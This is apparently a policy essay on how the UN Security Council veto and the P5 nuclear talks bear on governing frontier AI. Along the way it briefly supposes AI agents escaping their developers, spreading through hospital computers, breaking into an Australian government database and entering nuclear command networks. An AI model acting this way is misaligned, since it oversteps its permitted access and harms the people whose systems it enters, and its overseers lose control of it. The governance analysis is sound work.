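Under every index, no draft passes without all five permanent members. The indices differ in how much credit they give the elected members who supply the other four votes. The last index gives them the most because it counts only coalitions of exactly nine, where losing any member would defeat the draft.

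The figures are also relevant to Russia's complaint about the Council's membership. In 1965 the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen by adding four elected seats. The permanent members' combined share of power on the Shapley-Shubik index fell only from 98.7 to 98.1 per cent, according to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*. Each elected member lost power because more of them shared the remainder. More elected seats for Africa and Asia would bring in more views but would hardly weaken the veto.

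All of these indices treat an abstention as a refusal, so they would count resolution 2504 as defeated, although it passed with four permanent members abstaining. The Shapley-Shubik index also treats every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely, when in practice Britain votes with the United States far more often than Russia does. It leaves out the aid, trade or threats that a large country can use to win votes, and the drafts that nobody proposes because a veto seems certain.

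For AI, the score's most serious omission is a state's ability to put a resolution into effect. Britain and the United States have the same score, but only the American government has direct authority over OpenAI. Britain could block a resolution on frontier models as easily as the United States could, but its vote in favour would do much less to make the resolution work.

### Developers' governments with vetoes

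Resolution 1540 targeted people whom no permanent member wanted to protect, but a resolution on loss of control over AI would partly target companies that some permanent members regard as national assets. The United States could veto an order to shut down an American company's AI agents, and China could do the same for a Chinese company.

In an emergency, the permanent members might not want to use their vetoes. If AI agents were spreading through hospital computers abroad, they could soon reach American hospitals, and the US government would have its own reasons to stop them. It might even welcome a resolution requiring other countries to disconnect infected servers. The veto is a bigger obstacle to precautions, such as a limit on training or a duty to admit inspectors. These would certainly burden a few companies now, to prevent a disaster that their governments may not believe will happen.

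If a company in a country without a veto developed a dangerous model, the Council could impose binding limits on that country over its objections, unless a permanent member chose to protect it. The permanent members could also design a rule that suited their own developers and kept everyone else from catching up. Other governments would have good reason to suspect this, and Pakistan made much the same complaint about nuclear weapons when the Council adopted resolution 1540.

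### The duty to abstain

The Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain, in Article 27(3), applies to permanent and elected members alike. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) sets out four conditions, all of which have to hold:

- the decision is not procedural;
- it falls under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, or under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies;
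- there is a dispute;
- the Council member is a party to it.

A permanent member can therefore always vote against Chapter VII sanctions on itself.

Members took the duty to abstain more seriously at first. In February 1946 Britain and France abstained on a complaint by Lebanon and Syria, but refused to concede that a dispute existed. India and Pakistan each abstained on their own conflict while they sat on the Council in the early 1950s. Only six members have abstained in recognition of the rule, and the last was Argentina in June 1960, over Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires.

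Russia's veto on Crimea shows how far the abstention rule has since fallen out of use. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid and urged the parties to settle their dispute peacefully. According to *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017), the wording placed the draft under Chapter VI, where the rule applies, but no member said that Russia had to abstain. Australia and Ukraine raised the rule only that October, at a debate on working methods.

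Permanent members have little reason to insist on the obligatory abstention rule, since each may want to vote on its own disputes one day. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* notes that the open protests have come mostly from smaller states such as Liechtenstein and New Zealand. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine revived scholars' interest in the rule, and Kato's *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (2025) offers an interpretation meant to bring it back into use.

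Even if the abstention rule were revived, it would help only a little with AI. Suppose Australia had asked the Council to investigate the OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government database. An investigation under Article 34 falls within Chapter VI, so the United States would have had to abstain if the two governments were in a dispute. But American officials could have replied that they had no quarrel with Australia and that a company's software, not the United States, had entered the database. Because the rule covers disputes between states, it fits loss of control particularly poorly. At best, it might help the Council establish what happened, but not order any action.

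### The Baruch Plan

The idea of removing the veto for one especially dangerous technology is almost as old as the UN. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. Since only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know at once that it was a violation.

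Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), made punishment central. He wanted penalties as immediate and certain as possible for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. The Charter allowed the Council to punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so he asked for an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

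His reason was that there would be too little time for long discussion. Once the authority had built plants in several countries, he thought, a government that seized one could make a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. AI agents that can copy themselves in minutes would leave far less time.

Baruch had based the plan on an American government study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, but he added automatic punishment, which went much further than the report did (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Delegates applauded the speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

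Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once controls and punishments were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to let in inspectors and give up its veto while only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come first. Within days Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. This would have required the United States to give up the bomb before anyone could check whether others were building one.

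On 30 December the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report that included the ban on vetoes. Gromyko said the plan violated the Charter (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

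The veto clause was probably not the only reason the Baruch Plan failed, and dropping it might not have changed the outcome. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Soviet documents in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable.

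Baruch was right that a ban is weak if the violator can veto the penalty. But deciding penalties by majority vote would not have made it safe to punish a great power, because the punishment could have led to war. Punishing a great power over AI could carry the same risk. In 1946 the United States was at least offering to hand its lead in a dangerous technology to an international body, whereas in 2026 it rejects such a body for AI.

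### The monitors of North Korea's sanctions

The veto can also end oversight that already exists. A panel of eight experts had investigated violations of the Council's sanctions on North Korea for 14 years, and the Council had renewed the panel's mandate unanimously each year. On 28 March 2024 the United States proposed extending it for another year. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft.

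Russia argued that the sanctions had failed to bring about talks, harmed ordinary North Koreans and had no end date. It accused the panel of recycling newspaper headlines and serving Western interests, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. It had asked for a clause ending all the sanctions after a year unless the Council renewed them. South Korea said Russia knew others could never accept this condition.

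The other explanation was that the panel had begun to report on Russia. North Korea was sending Russia missiles and ammunition for its war in Ukraine, in breach of the sanctions. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a CCTV camera to avoid "being caught red-handed". Some of Russia's complaints about the sanctions were reasonable, and China shared its concern about their humanitarian effects. But these complaints were arguments for changing the sanctions, and they don't explain very well why Russia needed to get rid of the panel monitoring violations.

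The panel stopped work on 30 April (Green, Gowan and Ungar 2024, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*). Russia could end the monitoring by itself, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date and lifting them would have required a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

The same thing could happen to a panel that monitored AI companies. If its mandate had to be renewed every year, any permanent member could close the panel by vetoing its renewal, and would be most tempted to do so just after the panel had found something embarrassing. An open-ended mandate would be safer once it existed but harder to obtain, since governments that are unsure about an arrangement like to know they can leave it.

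### Nuclear weapons in space

Four weeks later, Russia vetoed another draft, which mostly repeated a promise Russia had already made in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. All five permanent members belong to the treaty, which forbids putting nuclear weapons into orbit. In February 2024 the United States made public an intelligence finding that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the treaty. The Arms Control Association notes that a nuclear explosion in space would endanger more than 9,500 satellites.

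The United States and Japan then drafted a resolution, with more than 60 co-sponsors. It affirmed the treaty's ban and called on states not to develop nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction specifically designed for orbit. The record of the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024) gives the result of the 24 April vote.

Russia and China first proposed an amendment calling for urgent steps to keep all weapons out of space and for negotiations on a binding agreement. Seven members supported it, seven opposed it and Switzerland abstained, leaving it two votes short of the nine it needed. The original draft then got thirteen votes, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained.

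Vasily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, said that banning one kind of weapon without the others was like putting a roof on a house before building the walls. He said that the draft went beyond the treaty, that the Council was the wrong place for new restrictions, and that the Americans only wanted to vilify Russia. Japan answered that the treaty Russia and China had long proposed was impossible to verify and would not have covered threats such as the ground-launched missile Russia used to destroy a satellite in 2021. The American ambassador asked what Russia could be hiding if it was following the rules.

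On 20 May Russia put its own draft to a vote, combining much of the vetoed text with the failed amendment. Members split as before, seven to seven with one abstention. According to the United Nations' *For Second Time Since Late April Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever*, South Korea pointed out that many space systems have both civilian and military uses, which makes it hard to define a weapon in space. Drafters of a resolution on frontier AI would face a similar problem.

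Britain, France and the United States voted against Russia's draft, but these votes don't count as vetoes. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a permanent member's vote against a draft is a veto only if the draft would otherwise have enough support to pass. If two more members had supported Russia's draft, the same three votes would have counted as vetoes. The number of vetoes therefore understates how often permanent members vote against each other's proposals.

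At the April meeting, South Korea said the American and Japanese text could have been a meaningful step towards dealing with new fields, including AI. Its failure is discouraging for an AI resolution, because the text repeated an existing limit and a new one should be harder to agree on. But the draft followed a public accusation against Russia, which gave Russia a strong reason to oppose it. An AI text would meet similar resistance if it followed an accident involving an American or Chinese company.

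### Arguments for and against the veto

Defenders of the veto point to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The United States never joined the League, and Japan, Germany and Italy walked out in the 1930s. They argue that the veto gives powerful governments a reason to stay in the UN, because the Council can't give them orders they have rejected. It also stops the other members from voting for a conflict they could not win against a nuclear-armed state. When all five consent to a measure, the states best able to carry it out have at least agreed not to obstruct it.

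This argument also applies to AI. If a majority of the Council could order the United States to admit Chinese and Russian inspectors to OpenAI, the American government would probably refuse, and the Council would have shown only that its orders don't work. The veto might even make a first agreement easier, since a government that can block later enforcement risks less by accepting a general duty.

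The veto protects the states that can do the most damage from Council action, and it lets them protect their allies too. It also makes promises by the five permanent members hard to trust. Most UN members regard the veto as unequal, and there is no good reason why the winners of the Second World War should be the right states to decide on AI.

The defence of the veto is strongest when the Council is considering force or sanctions against a great power, and much weaker for fact-finding. Letting eight experts write reports about North Korea, for example, did not risk a war with Russia. The founders argued that an investigation may lead to enforcement, but a permanent member could still veto the enforcement. A rule that let the Council investigate AI without a veto would therefore keep most of the veto's usefulness to the permanent members. They would still have to agree to the rule, and a government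 with something to hide would see the reports themselves as a threat.

### Attempts to work around it

Formally removing or narrowing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by every permanent member. Other governments have therefore looked for ways to discourage vetoes or make them less final.

In 1950 the General Assembly adopted a procedure called Uniting for Peace, which lets it take up a threat when a veto keeps the Council from acting. Nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly, and a veto can't stop them. The Assembly can then recommend action, including the use of force, but it can't oblige anyone to act.

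France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to give up the veto voluntarily in cases of mass atrocities. A wider code of conduct asks all Council members not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain and France have signed the code, but China, Russia and the United States have not. The code would not cover an AI accident, however many people died, because nobody would have committed an atrocity.

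Since April 2022 the General Assembly has also held a debate after each veto, normally within ten working days. In the debate after Russia's space veto, speakers called for a binding agreement to keep space peaceful, according to the United Nations' *‘Outer Space Should Never Be an Arena for Militarization’*. These debates make a government explain itself to the whole UN membership, but that did not stop Russia from casting the space veto a few weeks after its veto on North Korea. A debate over an AI veto would probably embarrass the United States even less, since American officials already state their objections openly at the UN.

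A more powerful device is to change what happens if the Council does nothing. In its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal, the Council agreed that its old sanctions would return after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. According to SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025), two drafts to prevent or delay their return got only four votes each in September 2025. Even if the drafts had received the nine votes they needed, Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed them. A similar clause for AI could make restrictions on a developer take effect automatically after a serious incident, so that a permanent member could not protect its own company with a veto. But that member would first have to refrain from vetoing the clause, which would apply to its own companies, whereas the 2015 clause applied to Iran.

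## The five nuclear powers' talks as a precedent

Since 2009 the five permanent members have also held talks as the nuclear-weapon states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. In these talks, which diplomats call the P5 process, they take no votes and have no elected members to win over. A great-power club on AI would need a confidential forum, and the P5 process is the closest thing the five already have.

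### Why the same five countries

The NPT recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so. The same five countries hold the permanent seats on the Security Council, which is partly a coincidence. The UN's founders assigned those seats in June 1945, about three weeks before the first nuclear test, and the government in Beijing took over China's seat only in 1971. Chandley (2015) calls "P5 process" a common but inaccurate name for the talks. The five attend because of their status under the treaty, not their seats on the Council.

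India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so these four nuclear-armed states don't take part.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members other than the five nuclear powers gave up the option of nuclear weapons, and Article VI commits the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Many governments doubted that the five were keeping this commitment. In 2008 Des Browne, the British defence secretary, offered to host a conference of the five countries' nuclear laboratories on how to verify disarmament. The offer grew into regular diplomatic talks. According to the European Leadership Network (2019), a group of security experts and former officials, the talks aimed to convince other states that the five took their obligations seriously and to build enough trust among the five for disarmament later.

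### How the talks work and what they have produced

The chair rotates, in recent years about once a year. The process has no secretariat, so the government in the chair convenes the meetings. Senior officials attend at undersecretary or deputy minister rank, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Potential of the P5 Process*, and experts also hold working-level meetings. The five work by consensus. Sahil Shah, in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), stresses that they use the process to consult, not to negotiate.

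The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026) reproduces joint statements that describe some of the early work. In London in September 2009, officials considered sharing definitions of nuclear terms and information about their stated policies on nuclear weapons and their use. They also discussed how to respond to nuclear accidents. In 2011 they set up a working group, led by China, on a common glossary. In 2012 the United States showed the others the communications centre it uses to exchange notifications under its arms control agreements. A year later, American and Russian officials briefed the other three on how New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, was working.

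The glossary came out in 2015, six years after the first conference. The five had also adopted a standard format for national reports in 2013, which Britain was still using in 2026, according to the UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference*. A critical assessment from the European Leadership Network says these efforts impressed only the people directly involved. That seems a little harsh on the glossary, because officials working in four languages can easily misread each other's terms. Still, none of the five is known to have given up a weapon because of this work.

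After a pause in 2017 and 2018, China restarted the process in 2019. The five issued their best-known statement on 3 January 2022, when their leaders jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had first used the sentence in 1985. The five leaders also said that none of their nuclear weapons targeted one another or any other state, and that each intended to strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended use.

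Seven weeks after the statement, Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Vladimir Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto heightened alert. The statement does not appear to have restrained him. Other governments could quote it when criticizing Russia, which had some value, but not much for Ukraine while it was under attack.

### What survived the invasion of Ukraine

The talks continued at a lower level. Russia chaired them in 2023 and 2024, and officials from all five countries met in Riyadh in February 2024 and in Geneva that July. China then took over and convened experts in Dubai in December 2024 to discuss nuclear doctrines. Britain became chair in September 2025 and had held two meetings by the end of the year.

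Western governments broadly refused to treat Russia as a normal partner, and Shah says this made Britain cautious about widening the agenda or sending more senior officials. Talks continued on two subjects, doctrine and the reduction of nuclear risks. He describes the sessions on doctrine as mostly formal presentations. The five have mainly used the discussions of risk to tell each other what they find threatening. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, resisted new measures, although both had recently become more willing to talk about particular tools.

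The next test was the NPT Review Conference, where the treaty's members normally review its progress every five years. The 2026 conference ended in New York in May without an agreed outcome, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed. At a parliamentary forum in June, summarised by British Pugwash (2026), a speaker listed Britain's contributions to the conference, including its leadership of the P5 process, a national report, working papers and side events. The list didn't include a joint text by the five, although Shah had expected them to seek one, as they traditionally do before the conference.

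The process showed that the five nuclear powers were still talking, but it produced no result that could rescue the conference. It doesn't deserve all the blame, since the five are only a small part of the NPT's membership. But in 2022 Russia alone had blocked the final document, despite years of private talks with the other four.

Even a poor forum can be valuable if it regularly brings two wary governments together, as the P5 talks did in 2026. American and Chinese officials held most of that year's working-level nuclear discussions on the sidelines of P5 gatherings, according to CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. One of CNN's sources said that China had raised the idea of visits to each other's nuclear sites. Nothing had come of it by October, and China still refused to discuss limits on its growing arsenal.

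### Human control over nuclear weapons

The five countries have addressed AI in their nuclear policies mainly by promising to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Each has made some version of this promise. The wording below comes mostly from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Date and text | Who | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
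| August 2022, paper for the NPT conference | Britain, France, United States | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024, leaders' meeting in Lima | China, United States | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2025, arms control white paper | China | All relevant weapons systems, with people taking ultimate responsibility |
| 2026, national report to the NPT conference | Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by top leaders |
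| May 2026, national report to the NPT conference | United States | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |

Britain had made its own pledge in June 2022 and encouraged the other nuclear-weapon states to follow. In 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment as the other three, as TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* reported. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement in Lima that November. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, see the statement as echoing the 2022 paper.

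The 2022 text is broader than the Lima statement because "informing" a decision includes the warnings and advice that reach a leader beforehand. The Lima statement covers only the decision. If software generated a warning of incoming missiles and a president had four minutes to approve a response, that government would arguably have kept its Lima commitment but might have broken the one from 2022.

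Russia's position is less clear. In comments to the UN in December 2024, it called human control an important constraint on military AI but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. That history may give Russia another reason not to want outsiders to define human control, though Russia has not given this as an explanation.

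As far as the public record shows, the five have never jointly made the promise. The Arms Control Association describes the current position as a "broad but loose consensus". Part of the problem is who writes the text. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which called for human control of nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The article says these governments found the language vague and thought it could restrict their military development, which is plausible, although Pravda.Ru is a weak source.

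Three of the five had an opportunity to agree on limits on AI in nuclear command in November 2026, when Xi, Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로…미·중·러, APEC서 공동성명 조율 중* (김, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that such limits had become a main item in the preparations, partly because agreement looked easier there than on Ukraine. The leaders' declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. In it, the three leaders repeated the January 2022 sentence about nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no date for it.

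The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI must not take major military actions autonomously, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons. But this is one side's spoken account of a private conversation that did not include Russia, Britain or France.

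### Has AI been on the agenda of the five?

For most of the period, the five nuclear powers do not appear to have discussed AI in their talks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, said that the process did not cover the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. In April 2026, Shah still saw no structured discussion of AI among the five. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association wrote that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice.

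Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reported in November that the five were consulting behind closed doors on strategic stability and AI risk. If that is right, the subject is new to the agenda, and nobody has published a result. AI may also have come up earlier without a press release. No published summary of the talks since 2024 mentions frontier models escaping their developers.

One reason for the silence may be a crowded agenda. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at Biden's National Security Council, recalls nuclear specialists asking why they should discuss AI at all when they had plenty of other problems, such as how many weapons the United States needed.

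### How far the comparison holds

The comparison is weakest on the treaty. The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that tested a nuclear device before 1967, which singles out the five. It gives them duties and requires them to explain their conduct to other governments at regular conferences. No AI treaty does anything like this. The five could declare themselves responsible for AI, but other countries would question their authority, and their early nuclear tests would be a poor justification for it.

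Frontier AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns the technology. Browne could suggest a conference of nuclear laboratories because governments control those laboratories and can tell them to attend. An American delegation discussing frontier models would have to rely on companies, which might refuse to let it share their information with China. Governments do decide what AI to install in nuclear command, so that is a much more natural subject for the five powers than frontier AI in general.

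Governments can also count nuclear weapons, at least roughly. CNN gives about 5,000 warheads for the United States and 600 for China. New START limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Governments cannot count frontier models in a comparable way, because people can copy them.

The five have never verified anything together, so verification weakens the comparison less than one might expect. They compared research on verification, such as a British-Norwegian project on how to check that a state has dismantled its warheads. Inspections took place under American-Russian treaties such as New START, which expired in February 2026. The P5 process therefore shows only that the five can talk without verification, and it provides very little evidence about whether they could enforce limits on AI.

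Even a promise of human control would be hard to check. An inspector who saw an officer beside a launch console still wouldn't know whether the officer ever questions the software's output. To find out, other countries would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, which none of the five is likely to give.

The five also have different stakes in nuclear weapons and frontier AI. Each has enough nuclear weapons to do terrible damage to the others, so each has something to offer and something to fear. In frontier AI, Britain, France and Russia have much less to offer than the United States and China. But all five have nuclear command networks, and none wants an AI agent to break into one. Such a break-in is where loss of control over AI and nuclear war overlap most directly. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*,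 American and Chinese experts warn that a government might then have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

Talks among the five on AI would provoke much the same resentment from outsiders as their nuclear talks. Berger, in *Great Expectations*, calls the P5 process "largely opaque" and notes that non-nuclear states consider the disarmament pledges largely unfulfilled. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, saw a growing loss of faith in the NPT at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference. The Shenzhen summit brought out a similar feeling about big powers in general. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," said Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

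AI could make this worse. The NPT offered non-nuclear states help with civilian nuclear power in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons. Governments that already complain about access to chips and models would want to know what they would gain from a private arrangement among the five, and nobody has proposed an answer.

### Proposals for talks on AI

Most published proposals are about AI in nuclear command, not frontier AI as a whole. They are stronger than a statement of principle but weaker than a restriction.

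The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for responsible use of AI in the nuclear domain* suggests that the five powers begin with joint political declarations, which could eventually lead to a global agreement. Signatories would accept human control, transparency, explainability and respect for the laws of war. The proposal draws on discussions from 2022 to 2024 among experts from all five countries. GCSP's *High level roundtable interface between artificial intelligence and nuclear command* summarises a further round of this kind, held in Geneva in December 2024. The participants were experts who didn't have to commit their governments to anything. They generally welcomed the recent promises of human control, but disagreed too much for the summary to be a consensus document.

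Explainability is likely to be contentious, because Russia rejected the use of the term in international agreements in December 2024. The declaration would have to omit the term or define it in a way Russia accepted. Many current AI systems also can't reliably explain their outputs.

Shah's proposal is more modest and fits the forum better. He wants the five to include technologists in their delegations and perhaps set up a working group on AI. The group would study how AI affects crises, such as by leaving less time for decisions or making it harder to tell whether a message is genuine. It would also work towards minimum standards, including one for human control. Shah also wants the five to map their existing crisis communication lines and find the gaps.

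*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a report on the five countries' views, calls for a bolder step: a quick moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models into nuclear command. This would address the danger more directly than a declaration because it would keep those models out of systems where they could mislead leaders. But the five would first have to agree on which models are high-risk, and none could easily check whether the others were complying. A ban on all AI would be too broad because it would block uses that *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes as beneficial, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

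Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have made proposals for the United States and China alone. Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants an explicit ban on AI attacking such systems autonomously and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the term for very different levels of automation. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed these ideas. The two countries' AI dialogue of 2026 would be a more obvious place to discuss them than a meeting of the five nuclear powers.

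### Objections to the proposals

Few critics have written specifically against P5 talks on AI, but several objections to the process and to promises of human control apply.

Human control may be the wrong focus. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) observes that governments' approaches still centre on keeping a "human in the loop" in nuclear command, although AI has advanced a great deal. The Arms Control Association considers such commitments meaningful first steps but thinks they leave out other risks that experts have identified. A person who must approve an attack may still rely on a faulty warning from a machine. If the five powers spent years agreeing that a human must authorise any nuclear launch, they could end up with a promise that they all already keep and that does little to reduce the danger.

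That objection is right about the limits of the promise, but it does not show that the promise is useless.

A shared text would give officials in each country a reason to object to proposals for more automation. It would also be a starting point for the harder question of what may inform the decision.

Another worry is that AI would overload a weak forum. Shah himself warns against expecting too much from the P5 process and says no chair can make up for a lack of political will. Russia and China have resisted new risk-reduction measures there, so a working group on AI could easily produce only more prepared presentations. Defenders can reply that AI might be easier to discuss than the older subjects. Perry World House suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may have more potential than other agreements on either AI or nuclear weapons. AI was not mentioned at the Shenzhen summit,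 which counts somewhat against this, but one summit is weak evidence.

### What could carry over to AI

Shared definitions are probably the easiest part of the nuclear talks to copy. The five could agree on what counts as an AI incident, an autonomous agent or human control without accepting any limit. Russia says it objects to undefined terms, so an offer to define them would also test whether that is its real objection. However, the nuclear glossary took about four years from the creation of the working group to publication, and frontier AI would change greatly in that time. A list of ten terms that officials revise every year would therefore be more useful than a complete dictionary.

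Crisis contacts could matter more. The United States and Russia each run a nuclear risk reduction centre around the clock, and Shah says the two have never lost contact. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* recounts that on 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to reassure the Kremlin that their defensive measures were not aimed at Russia. If an AI agent ran out of control, a state could send a similar message explaining that the agent was its own, that nobody had ordered it to enter the other state's network, and what was known about stopping it.

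Not all ten pairs among the five countries have a comparable line, and China has no equivalent centre. A line's usefulness would also depend on the information each government had. If a company took three days to tell the US government about an escaped AI agent, the American officer on duty would have nothing useful to tell the Chinese government until then.

The five could also realistically agree on a narrow joint statement. It could say that only people will decide to use nuclear weapons, which each has already said in some form, and that none of the five will let an AI system attack another's nuclear command on its own initiative. The leaders issued their 2022 statement without a Council vote and could do the same here. The new statement's value would be limited, since one signatory was making nuclear threats within weeks of signing the 2022 text.

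None of this would limit the training of frontier models or let inspectors into the companies that build them. The P5 process has never produced a binding limit even on nuclear weapons, which its members own, count and understand well. For AI, such a limit would have to come first from the governments with authority over the leading developers, and the five have very unequal shares of that authority.

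## Which veto holders have frontier AI

The leading AI developers are under the authority of the United States and China, which both have a veto. Of the other three veto holders, Britain, France and Russia, only France has a developer near the top of the field, Mistral.

### How far apart the models are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. The index is useful for comparing countries because the company runs the same tests on every model. But it measures how well a model does ordinary work, and a high score doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or whether its developer can control it.

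In late November 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic's lead over other American companies was much smaller. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, according to Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze*. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, the same as Fable on its second most expensive setting, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

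France's best entry, a preview of Mistral Large 4, scored 38 in early October on an older version of the index, so its score can't be compared with the 65 and the 47. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, called the preview the best model from outside the United States and China.

The gap between models depends heavily on the version of the index. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 with version 5, in which 60 per cent of the score depends on questions or answers that developers can't see in advance. Kimi, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download or soon will be able to), was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one. Large 4 had trailed an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai on the old version. Z.ai's best model scored only 32 on the new one, so Large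 4 would probably score about 32 or lower.

No Russian model appears in the chart accompanying Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Of the 16 developers shown, eight are American, seven are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French. The chart covers 27 of the 734 models in the company's database, so the rest could include a Russian model, but it is unlikely to be a strong one.

China is much closer on other measures. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, reported a gap of about 3 per cent in early October, the smallest on record. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1527 points in the last week of November. The best Chinese model ranked 22nd with 1488, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap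 means that voters would prefer the American model only about 56 per cent of the time. The difference is larger on hard scientific tasks. On one of the index's tests of these, Kimi scored 34 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent.

The time lag between American and Chinese models may be a better measure for the Council's purposes. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that Chinese models are six and a half months behind American ones, and according to Tom's Hardware the lag could grow to nine months. A dangerous ability in an American model would therefore probably appear in a Chinese model within a year. American restraint alone would delay the danger only briefly, which is a good reason for Washington to want China in any agreement.

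### Computing power and chips

The gap between the United States and China is far wider in computing power than in models. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and much of China's comes from American chips. Chinese companies have made up for this partly by getting more out of each chip.

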